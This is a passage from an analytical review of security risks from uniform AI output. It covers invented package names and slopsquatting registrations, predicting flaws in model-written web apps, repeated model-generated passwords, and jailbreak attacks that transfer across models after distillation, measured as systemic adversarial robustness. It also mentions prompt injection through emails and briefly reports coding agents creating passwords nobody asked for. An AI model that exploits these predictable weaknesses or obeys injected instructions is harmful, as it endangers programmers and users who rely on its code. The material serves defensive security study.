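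Most of the names are also hard to guess without asking a model. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names in the 2024 study were within two single-character edits of a real package name, and nearly half were at least six edits away.

### Names that several models invent

In the 2024 data, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one model, although the 16 models included several from the same families. Spracklen and colleagues conclude that invented names are generally specific to a model. But their count treats a name that appeared once the same as one that appeared hundreds of times. The remaining 19% is also a large number of names, about 14,500 of the 76,489 invented in Python.

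In April 2026, Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models from four companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, Churilov checked the names in the 199,840 answers against the live registries and counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it. By this measure, the models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented name.

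These rates are similar to those of the best commercial models in 2024, but the two studies are only loosely comparable. Spracklen and colleagues asked the models to list packages and got about 3.9 mentions per sample, while Churilov read the names from the answers and got about 0.7. The same percentage therefore means far fewer invented names per answer in Churilov's newer study.

Churilov measures the overlap between two models by dividing the number of names that both invented by the number that either invented. The overlap averaged 0.219 across the ten pairs of models. If two models' lists are equally long, that means about 36% of the names on each list are also on the other. All five lists have 104 names in common.

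Those 104 names account for a large share of all the mentions. Churilov does not calculate the share, but it follows from the paper's counts of invented mentions for each model, which add up to 6,363:

| Names invented by | Distinct names | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| One to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |
| Total | 2,282 | 6,363 | 2.8 |

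The 104 names on all five lists are about 5% of the distinct names but about 42% of the mentions. An attacker who registered them would match about nine times as many mentions as one who registered 104 names picked at random from the full list. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a name must appear at least five times to be on all five lists. Even so, the 81% figure from 2024 probably understates how often models invent the same names, since the names they share can be the ones they use most.

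Each common name is still rare, appearing on average about once in 7,700 answers, and all 104 together appeared in at most 1.4% of answers. This may explain an apparently contrary result in *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which gave newer models prompts from real chatbot conversations and found one-off mistakes rather than an invented name that recurred across models. A typical common name from Churilov's list would be expected to appear less than once in 5,000 answers, so a study has to be very large to find such names.

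Attackers can't register all 104 names either. Four of them, with 148 mentions, begin with a prefix that belongs to an organisation on npm, and only that organisation can publish under it. The security company Socket judged the other 12 npm names available. The remaining 88 names are for PyPI, whose security team said its rules blocked many of the names on an earlier version of the list. Churilov doesn't estimate how many of the current 88 are available. An attacker could therefore register at most 100 names, which make up 40% of the invented mentions, and the true figure is probably well below that.

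### How rare the errors are on ordinary requests

A programmer's chance of getting an invented package name depends heavily on the request. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, gave six models 189 realistic Python tasks and found no invented packages in the 1,134 resulting programs. A naive check would have reported 24, all of them correct references to two real packages whose import names differ from their PyPI names.

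Churilov's models invented a package in 3.9% to 5.9% of their Python answers. At those rates, Hillah and colleagues should have found between 44 and 67 affected programs, so chance can't explain the difference. The prompts probably explain most of it. The realistic tasks mostly call for well-known libraries, which models can use correctly. A language model wrote half of Churilov's prompts from descriptions of popular packages, and those prompts led to invented names about twice as often as questions from the programming website Stack Overflow. Churilov counted install commands as well as imports, and acknowledges that the inventions may include some correct but uncommon import names.

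Hillah and colleagues ran a second test with 100 prompts that asked for niche or made-up libraries by name, and 244 of the 600 resulting programs (41%) used a package that did not exist. These errors are easy to predict only because the user supplied the name, so they are weak evidence of which names a model invents on its own.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found a similar contrast in a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With one retry allowed, it failed to produce an acceptable program on 0% to 10% of routine requests and on 40% to 73% of those designed to elicit a false name. They also report that about half of the names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI as suspicious lookalikes. That claim is weaker than it sounds because 36 of the 90 flags on existing names were for a single name, the one Python code normally uses for a popular image-processing library.

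For routine work with popular libraries, e may be close to zero, so concentration hardly matters. The risk comes from requests about unusual or recent software. Spracklen and colleagues found that all 16 models they tested invented Python packages more often when the prompts concerned topics or packages popular in the previous year.

### What happened to the invented names

By November 2026, about six months after Churilov's test, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. Their motives are mostly unknown. One package had contained malware, and npm had already replaced it with a placeholder. Another was openly a name reservation, and a third was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

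Researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers out. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless package whose author tells anyone who installs it that they failed to check whether ChatGPT had referred to something real.

It is also unclear whether 1.1% is high. Both registries keep growing, and new projects will sometimes take a plausible name by coincidence. Churilov's study did not track similar names that no model had suggested, so it cannot show that people were seeking out the names models invented.

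One of the 104 names that all five models invented was registered (1.0%), compared with 24 of the other 2,178 (1.1%). If attackers were sampling several models and registering the names invented most often, the shared names should have had a higher rate. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate preference for shared names, and registry rules protect some of them.

Churilov's list of common names was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026, which allowed a test of whether publishing names leads to their registration. The main test compared names on the list with unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, matched for frequency and length. None of the 87 published names was registered, while two of the 101 unpublished names were. The 95% confidence interval excludes an increase in the registration rate of more than 2.5 percentage points.

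The result doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe. Churilov calculates that a study of this size could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The archive containing the list had only 20 downloads, so few people may have seen it, and a more widely seen list could have a different effect.

The models suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the test. The registries had since removed the malware, and npm's own placeholders now occupy the 13 names that were on npm. This is evidence that models can send programmers to names that were once dangerous, but it doesn't show that attackers took the names from models. The attackers may have chosen them for their resemblance to real packages.

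### Documented attacks

In tests, people or automated systems have downloaded packages with invented names. In early 2024, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Security scanners and sites that copy the registry also download packages, so probably fewer than 30,000 people were misled.

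In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered an npm package name that a model had apparently created by merging the names of two real tools. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 code repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. The new, empty package began to receive downloads. Aikido traced the name to a single upload of 47 model-written instruction files, which other people then copied and translated.

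This case had little to do with low output diversity. A model had to invent the name only once, and people then spread it by copying the files. Even a model whose errors were all different could cause the same problem if its output reached enough repositories. An attacker could then find the name by searching public code, without sampling any model.

*Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours in August 2026, using plausible names of the kind that models invent. That resemblance doesn't establish that the attackers got the names from a model or that any model recommended them. The campaign's size does show that attackers don't have to rely on guessing a single name. Publishing is free, so they can register hundreds of guesses, which partly compensates when models'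 invented names vary widely.

*Slopsquatting Attacks*, an article by the security vendor Xygeni, describes a malicious npm package whose name models suggest in place of a real one. The package still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had put it under a security hold, which normally replaces malicious code with a placeholder. The downloads therefore more likely show continued demand for the name rather than continued harm, although Xygeni treats them as a sign that people were still falling victim to the attack.

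AI agents that install software themselves may remove the last human check. In July 2026, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that researchers had demonstrated an attack that used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026), a company blog post, gives a second-hand account of a near miss in which an engineer checked a package that a coding agent had recommended and found that it was malicious. The post is weak evidence for the details.

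None of these cases involved a confirmed break-in through a package name that a model invented. Slopsquatting is clearly possible, and at least one package registered under an invented name carried malware, but there is little public evidence of harm. Some cases could go unnoticed because victims may not know where a bad package name came from.

### Does preference tuning make the names repeat?

Churilov suggests two plausible causes of the common names that don't involve preference tuning. First, tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name or by the name it has in code, and model developers train on much of the same public text. Second, models may extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. Models could learn both habits in pretraining, and the names fit this explanation. Of the 104 common names, 54 are one edit away from a real package name, and in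 the 2024 study, 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, tested 14 models from six families on Rust, another programming language, and found that they invented packages at similar rates. The errors fell into four recurring patterns of confusion specific to Rust, such as treating part of the language's standard library as an external package. The security risk is less direct than in the other studies, because mentioning a package in Rust source code doesn't by itself download it.

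The names invented by the two Claude models Churilov tested had an overlap of 0.176, almost the lowest of any pair. The highest overlap, 0.342, was between models from different companies, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. This is evidence against the idea that each company's tuning determines which names its models invent, since models from the same company should then overlap most. The evidence is modest because Anthropic may have tuned its two models differently, and the DeepSeek and OpenAI models may share training data.

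The closest thing to a comparison of tuning methods in these studies concerns the rate of errors, not their repetition. Krishna and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and two versions that other companies had trained further. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package:

| Model | JavaScript | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 24.4% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
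| Dracarys (Abacus.AI) | 20.4% | 15.4% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.8% |

Further training can evidently change e a great deal, and it lowered e in every case here. But the companies used different data and methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. A model can also score well by using fewer external packages.

In a more controlled test, Spracklen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train two models on code and package lists that the tested models had produced. They first removed every invented name from this data. The rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7% for a DeepSeek model and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama. However, the DeepSeek model then solved only 25% of the problems on a coding test, down from 51%. The researchers did not report whether the remaining invented names became more repetitive.

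They also found that models that named fewer different packages invented a smaller share of them. This suggests that naming a narrower range of packages could make a model safer, because it would keep to well-known names. But the correlation is partly automatic, since each new invented name seems to add to the count of different packages. They also compared 16 different models, not one model before and after tuning.

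These studies show that post-trained models repeat invented package names and share some of them with each other, but not how much of either pattern was already present in the base models. Tuning could increase the danger, as the earlier formulas describe, if raters reject clumsy names but accept plausible ones. It could equally reduce the danger by teaching a model to use familiar packages or to admit that it doesn't know one. Running the stage-by-stage test of matching wrong answers proposed earlier on coding prompts would separate these effects.

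## Can outsiders guess the flaws and passwords in code that models write?

Invented package names are one kind of repeated mistake in model-written code. Models also write security flaws into programs and sometimes make up the passwords that protect those programs. If a model makes the same choices every time, someone who has never seen a program's source code might find its weak points by asking the same model for similar programs.

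### Is model-written code more alike than human code?

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared correct human and model solutions to 100 easy problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They used 20 human solutions per problem and at least 20 each from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms. On a plagiarism detector, a tool for finding matching stretches of code, the human solutions scored zero on every problem, while the models' solutions scored very high.

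The human solutions came from many people, while each set of model solutions came from one model. One person who solved the same problem 20 times might be just as repetitive. But comparing many people with one model is still the right way to judge what an attacker could exploit, because thousands of programmers may now ask the same model.

The models' more uniform code was sometimes better than human code. GPT-4's solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission, and the correct ones ran faster and used less memory. Claude 3's solutions, however, were less efficient than the human ones.

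Wu and colleagues predict that similar code will lead to the same vulnerabilities at many companies, but they didn't look for any in the code they studied. Those programs would be a poor place to look, since they solve contest problems and just read input and print an answer. The paper also couldn't test how training affects code, because the open models it tried failed to solve the problems. Its comparison of training methods covers only book reviews. Human reviews were almost entirely positive for 2.8% of books, compared with 5.9% for reviews written by the Llama 2 base model, 44.7% for a version with SFT and 82.1% for one with RLHF. Different teams trained the two tuned versions on different data, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

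Programmers can also change what a model gives them. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 public Python programs submitted to 285 data-science contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, programs for the same contest became more alike in their literal text, but an embedding-based measure of their overall approach showed no significant change.

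The clearest convergence was in the random seed, a number that makes a program's random draws repeatable. Any number will do, but many programmers choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42. The share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and rose by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives 0.9 for the later period, but in the regression that figure is the increase over the earlier trend.)

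Variable names and routines for loading and plotting data also converged, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. Burtch suggests this is because programmers tell the assistant which algorithm they want and leave the details to it. Security often depends on such details. Someone who asks for a login page, for example, may not say how many failed attempts it should allow. Varied approaches therefore add little security if the unspecified parts are the same everywhere.

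The finding about approach is also less firm than the one about text. Contests with a larger share of apparently AI-written comments had programs that were more alike in both text and approach, though the link with approach was only about half as strong. Kaggle contestants also have a reason to try something different, unlike a programmer building a routine company website.

### Predicting hidden flaws from visible features

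Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the visible features of a web application reveal flaws in its hidden code. They used six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote 125 applications, such as online shops and dashboards. The researchers scanned the source code for insecure patterns with two programs, CodeQL and Semgrep, and recorded which flaws tended to occur with which features, such as a login form or a file upload. They then used each model's record to predict the flaws in 25 new applications by the same model. The study covered 1,050 applications in total, including 150 smaller ones from a second test set.

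At least one prediction matched a CodeQL finding in 69.4% of the new applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of flaws picked at random. For Semgrep, the figures were 72.5% and 20.3%. The predictions stopped improving once the record drew on about 20 sample applications, and the whole study cost $419.

A match means that the scanner flagged the predicted type of flaw, not that anyone could break in. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were real insecure patterns. The predictions for each application averaged about five flaw types for CodeQL and eight for Semgrep. For five of the six models, nearly two-thirds or more of the predictions were wrong. An attacker would still have to test each one, but five to eight is few enough to test.

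The headline rates also seem to leave out applications in which the scanner found nothing. The published confidence intervals are consistent with 68 matches in 98 applications for CodeQL and 87 in 120 for Semgrep, but the six models wrote 150 new applications in total. Counting all 150 would lower the rates to 45% for CodeQL and 58% for Semgrep.

A more serious concern is how the researchers identified the features. They used software that read the source code, and checked by hand that the results matched what a visitor could see. But the procedure they describe starts from lines a scanner has flagged. If they also used it on the new applications, they started their predictions from features already known to contain flaws, and an outsider wouldn't know which features those were.

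Most individual flaws did not recur when the task was reworded. The researchers gave each model the same task in five wordings and counted every combination of feature and flaw that appeared at least once. Only 12% of these combinations appeared under more than one wording for Grok, and 36% for Composer, the most repetitive model. An attacker who saw a flaw in one sample application therefore couldn't count on finding it in the next. The predictions worked because they drew on many samples and included several guesses per application.

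Random picks are also a weak baseline, because they give rare flaws the same chance as common ones. Kordonsky and colleagues addressed this by removing the three most common flaw types from both the predictions and the findings. The match rate for Semgrep was still 63.6%, compared with 18.3% for random picks. A handful of very common flaws therefore can't explain the result, but a harder test would compare the predictions with the same fixed list of common flaws for every application.

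### Does the attacker need to know which model wrote the code?

To test how much the predictions depended on the model, Kordonsky and colleagues used the wrong model's record. Coverage, the share of the flaw types Semgrep flagged in an application that the predictions included, fell by 16.4 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.36. These figures imply a fall from about 62% to 46%, so the wrong record still gave about three-quarters of the original coverage.

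The researchers stress the loss, which shows that models have distinct habits. But what remained may matter more to an attacker, who can do fairly well with any model's record even without knowing which model wrote an application. Similarly, models from different companies invented some of the same package names.

The published records for five of the six models list a missing limit on how often a visitor can send requests, which would let an attacker try many passwords quickly. For Claude Opus 4.5, that flaw appears beside 15 of the 22 listed features. Four models' records link file downloads to a flaw that lets visitors reach files outside the intended folder.

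A security expert might well guess the flaws and passwords without any data from a model. Kordonsky and colleagues acknowledge that testers already use an application's visible features to decide where to look, but they didn't compare their predictions with an expert's. They also didn't test the records on applications written by people. If the records predicted flaws in human code equally well, the pattern would be common to web development in general, and models might have learned it from public code.

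The study's other evidence for deep-seated habits is weak. Flaws from one type of application, such as online shops, turned up among the other types more often than they recurred within their own type. The researchers take this as a sign that the flaws come from the model rather than the type of application. But a flaw had to appear in two applications of the same type to count as recurring, whereas a single appearance anywhere in the four other types counted as a transfer. This difference in counting would produce a gap even if the type of application made no difference. If every flaw occurred in 2% of applications of every type, with 30 applications per type, the score would be 27% within types and 91% across types.

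All six models had gone through post-training, so the study can't show whether their base versions would write equally predictable flaws.

### The same password 18 times in 50

Concentrated output makes an existing error in a package name easier to exploit, but for passwords the concentration is itself the error, because a password is only useful if nobody can guess it. An attacker who first tries the model's most common password has a chance of success equal to that password's share of the passwords the model generates.

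Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, a 2026 article by a security company, describes what happened when researchers sent three models the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a new conversation. Press reports have given conflicting counts of the results, but the article lists 50 passwords for each model, one from each conversation. Counting them gives:

| Model | Different passwords in 50 | Appearances of the most common | Pairs that match |
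|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 1 | 0% |

GPT-5.2 often gave several passwords at once, and the table uses only the first. Its passwords rarely repeated in full, but they were far from random, and 44 of the 50 began with the same letter.

Passwords from a single model are strongly concentrated on certain choices, but no password appears in more than one model's list. An attacker would therefore need a separate list for each of the three models, even though all three mix letters, digits and symbols in a similar way.

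Passwords from the first test also reappeared in new samples. Irregular ran the first test at temperature 0.7 and then drew ten more passwords from Claude at 1.0, the highest setting available for Claude. The most common password from the first test appeared twice, and two of the others were also on the first list. An attacker holding the 30 passwords from the first test would have had four of the ten new ones. At temperature 0, Claude gave the most common password all ten times.

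### Why 27 bits can mean one guess in three

Password strength is usually measured in bits. A password chosen at random from 2ᵇ equally likely possibilities has b bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A random 16-character password drawn from 70 characters has about 98 bits. Irregular estimates that Claude's passwords have about 27 bits, equivalent to a random choice from about 134 million passwords, and that GPT-5.2's have about 20 bits, equivalent to a random choice from about one million.

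But Claude produces some passwords more often than others. The most common one made up 36% of the sample, so an attacker who tries it first succeeds about a third of the time. Min-entropy expresses this chance in bits, as −log₂ of the most common password's probability, and −log₂ 0.36 is about 1.5. With only fifty samples, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from 24% to 50%, or roughly 2 bits down to 1.

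Irregular's estimates use Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which averages over all the passwords a model might produce. Many rare passwords can raise this average without protecting users who received a common one. Suppose a model gives one password 36% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 2⁴⁰ others, about a trillion. Its Shannon entropy is 26.5 bits, but its min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely password, is 1.5 bits. An attacker who tried the most likely password first would succeed against 36% of users, though the other passwords would be almost impossible to guess.

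The 27-bit figure is probably too high even as a Shannon entropy. Irregular measured how varied the characters were at each position and added the results, which treats the characters as independent, but the first few often reveal most of the rest. Applying the entropy formula to the 50 whole passwords gives only 4.0 bits, which is too low because a sample of 50 misses most of the rare passwords.

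For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the model's own probability for each character, given the ones before it. This method accounts for dependence between characters, but Irregular applied it to only one password, in which one character had a probability of 99.7%.

The right measure depends on the attack. If a website locks an account after a few failed attempts, an attacker can try only the most likely passwords, so min-entropy is the better measure. Someone who has stolen a file of weakly scrambled passwords can try millions of guesses, and then 20 or 27 bits is also far too little. *Enhancing Password Security Through a High-Accuracy Scoring Framework Using Random Forests* (2025) notes that a standard entropy score has been a poor predictor of how well passwords resist real guessing attacks, and that researchers now prefer to measure the effort needed to guess them.

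The attacker also has to suspect that a model wrote the password. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) reports that a password-guessing tool recovered only a very small percentage of the strong passwords that language models had written. Irregular's figures apply to an attacker who has sampled the right model with a similar request.

### Do these passwords protect anything real?

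Irregular searched the code-hosting site GitHub for character sequences typical of Claude's and Gemini's passwords and found dozens of examples, including some in test code and set-up instructions. Models' passwords have evidently reached public code, but the search doesn't show that they protect live systems, and the article reports no break-in.

Coding agents may be the more likely route for guessable passwords to get into code, because they sometimes create passwords that the programmer never asked for or noticed. An agent can easily run a proper random-number tool, and some of the agents Irregular tested usually did, but small changes in wording could alter this. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically used such a tool when asked to "generate" a password, but wrote one itself when asked to "suggest" one. Some agents created a random password when asked to set up a "secure" database, but did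 not always do so when the request left out that word.

### Does tuning make models easier to guess?

None of the password tests included a base model. The closest evidence comes from *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), which compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three of the tuned versions came from successive stages of the Tulu 3 recipe, and the fourth was Meta's own.

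One of their tests was a game of hide-and-seek, in which the model picks one of seven hiding places and a computer opponent searches the place the model is most likely to choose. The opponent's success rate is the same quantity as an attacker's chance on the first guess:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 59.1% | 46.9% |
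| Tulu 3 after DPO | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Tulu 3 after RLVR | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| Meta's tuned version | 56.5% | 69.0% |
| Perfectly random player | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Post-training made the model much easier to find. In the Tulu 3 versions, SFT added 22 to 26 percentage points, DPO added another 16 to 18, and RLVR added only 2 or 3. Preference tuning therefore accounts for a substantial part of the increase, but SFT accounts for more. The opponent had direct access to the model's probabilities, which an outsider would have to estimate by sampling.

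The models' choice of a random whole number from 0 to 10 shows a similar pattern. West and Potts drew 1,500 numbers from each version. The tuned versions strongly favoured 7, and their choices were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The SFT version was the least uneven of the tuned versions. The base model also chose 7 most often, as people often do, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing bias.

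When asked for ten numbers at once, however, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 versions used the 11 numbers more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none, yet every tuned version most often produced none. Output can therefore be evenly spread and still follow a predictable rule. Claude's passwords follow the same rule, since none of the 50 uses any character twice. About 16% of random 16-character passwords would have no repeats.

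These results make it plausible that tuning weakens passwords, but they don't show by how much, and even a modest change in the probability of each character greatly changes how often a whole password appears. For one 16-character password to appear 36% of the time, each character must have a probability of about 94% on average, given the characters before it. At 75% per character, the same password would appear only 1% of the time. A base model's most likely password could therefore be much the same as its tuned version's, but rarely appear in full.

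## Does similar training let one attack work on many models?

An attacker who relies on invented package names or guessable passwords has to wait for a model to make the mistake. Attackers can also write inputs that cause mistakes. Some inputs get a chatbot to help with a request its developer trained it to refuse, and others hide instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. If several models share a weakness, the same input can work on all of them. Two models can give the same wrong answers on a test and still be vulnerable to different attacks, so matching errors don't show whether models share such a weakness.

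### The argument about uniform software

Security researchers had a similar debate about operating systems. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Nearly all desktop computers ran Windows, so a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that infected one could infect the others the same way. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, which seldom strike every machine at once, but not against an attack that works on all of them. Geer and colleagues concluded that only running different kinds of software could limit the damage.

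Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the report, later qualified this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He notes that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and updates. Variety also takes money and expertise, and one system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that less skilled staff maintain. Two or three alternatives add little variety, and an intruder can enter a mixed network through whichever part is weakest.

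In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, Schneider (2008) describes a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop concluded that uniformity protects against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully, but makes attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging. It backed the plan and recommended adding small random differences between copies of a program, such as where it stores data in memory, so that an attack written for one copy would usually just crash another.

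A simple calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose ten systems each have a 5% chance of failing:

| Outcome | Failures are independent | All ten fail together or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one fails | 40% | 5% |
| At least five fail | 1 in 16,000 | 5% |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

An attacker is far more likely to compromise every machine when they are all alike, but a mix of machines gives the attacker more chances to break into at least one. Variety is therefore safer if a country can cope with losing a few hospitals' computers but not all of them, though a uniform network is safer if an intruder who gets into one machine can reach all the others.

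The calculation also assumes that the 5% stays fixed, which is unrealistic when someone is trying to cause the failures. An attack that works on ten identical systems is worth more than one that works on only one of ten different systems, so attackers will put more effort into finding it. Defenders likewise have more reason to find the flaw first.

### Harm without an attacker

Uniformity can also make decisions worse when there is no attack. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with software that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

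Suppose only one of three candidates is good. The software ranks that person first 65% of the time and each evaluator does so 55% of the time, with the rest of the order left to chance. If both firms use the software, one of them hires the good candidate 82.5% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, this rises to 84.8%, because the second evaluator judges independently and may spot the good candidate when the first doesn't. But if only one firm gives up the software, its own chance of hiring the good candidate falls from 41% to 39%, although that chance would be 42% if both firms did.

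The main reply is that the loss is limited. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; Robert Kleinberg, not Jon) study a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. They prove that when firms choose in their own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half what the best arrangement would achieve. In the three-candidate example, the best arrangement has one firm use the software and the other use its own evaluator. This finds the good candidate 88.2% of the time, so the loss from both firms using the software is only about 6%.

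This guarantee is less reassuring when someone attacks the software, because it assumes, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss can be unlimited if that assumption fails badly enough. An applicant who learned to fool the shared software could fool it at every firm that used it.

### Counting the attacks needed

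Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of how much the weaknesses of a group of models overlap. For a given task, such as getting an answer to one harmful request, systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen fraction of the models, divided by the number of models. A low score means the models have weaknesses in common. If it takes two attacks to defeat all eight models in a group, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. If no set of attacks can defeat the chosen fraction, the score is 1.

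Success rates against individual models can't show whether the models share a weakness. Suppose each of eight models is vulnerable to exactly one attack. The score is 0.125 if the same attack defeats them all and 1 if each model is vulnerable to a different attack, although each model is just as easy to defeat on its own in both cases.

Finding the fewest attacks that together defeat enough of the group is a version of the set cover problem, where each attack "covers" the models it defeats. Nobody can check every possible input, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for one attack that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest.

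This shortcut can overestimate the number of attacks needed to defeat every model. Suppose one attack defeats models 1, 2, 3 and 4, a second defeats 1, 2 and 5, and a third defeats 3, 4 and 6. The second and third together defeat all six models, but the shortcut starts with the first because it defeats the most models, and then needs both of the others. With eight models, the estimate could be up to about three times the true minimum even if every search found the best attack available. Real searches also miss some attacks, and no formula gives an upper limit on that error.

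### After training on the same teachers' outputs

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used this procedure to study distillation, where a "student" model learns from a "teacher". They compared models before distillation, after training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and after further training on reasoning written by Claude Opus. (The paper gives the Opus version as 4.6 in some places and 4.5 in others.) One group had eight models from five developers. The other had five Qwen models and one Llama model. The table shows the mean number of attacks needed per harmful request, over 100 requests:

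| Models to defeat | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1, then Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| All six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The number needed to defeat every model fell by 29% in the larger group and 47% in the smaller one. Most of the drop followed the DeepSeek-R1 training in the larger group and the Opus training in the smaller one, so neither teacher was consistently worse. Because the Opus training always came second, the effect of Opus as a teacher can't be separated from that of more training.

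The biggest gap in the evidence is that the researchers did not train a comparison group of eight models, each with a different teacher. The number of attacks might have fallen just as much in that group, which would suggest that the extra training caused the drop rather than the shared teacher.

Extra training could lower the count in at least two ways. It can make a model less likely to refuse, and a model that complies with the plain request counts as defeated without any special attack. This could have affected the eight models, which had already gone through post-training. The six were base models without safety training, according to the paper's appendix. Base models often don't answer requests at all, so teaching them to answer would also make them look easier to attack.

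Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. In a separate group of ten small language models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered systemic robustness by 15.0% but average individual robustness by only 5.3%. Systemic robustness also started to fall earlier in training.

But this score can fall sharply when just one model weakens. The test required attacks to defeat at least 85% of the group, or nine of the ten models. If two models resist every attack, the target can't be met and the score is 1. If one of those two then becomes vulnerable to an attack that already works on others, the score might drop to 0.3.

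The researchers saw a clearer separation in a test on programs that recognise handwritten digits. They used one teacher to label 240,000 images and trained 20 different student programs on them. An attacker needed fewer distinct attacks to defeat 85% of the students, while the students' individual robustness barely changed. However, the students had the same images as well as the same teacher. The teacher was 99.5% accurate on a standard test, so its labels were probably close to those people would have given, and the shared images may have mattered more than the teacher's peculiarities.

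Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used better controls in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. They trained more than 4,000 small networks on images, audio and text. Some learned from a teacher, some trained without one, and some had a "teacher" that gave every answer the same probability and so contained no information. The uninformative teacher often improved accuracy the most, so a change after distillation need not come from information in the teacher.

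Students resembled their real teachers more than the controls did in only some of the tests, and often only slightly. Where the resemblance was clear, training had increased agreement with the teacher's wrong answers more than with its right ones. This may be partly because accurate networks already agree on most right answers, which leaves little room for an increase. Still, the result supports the idea that students can inherit a teacher's errors.

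None of these experiments tested preference tuning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues varied distillation and did not measure output diversity. They had each model give its most likely answer, so their results can't show whether more varied answers would have made the attacks less reliable. A direct test would count the attacks needed against several open models before and after preference tuning, and measure the models' output diversity at both stages.

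### Which weaknesses pass between models?

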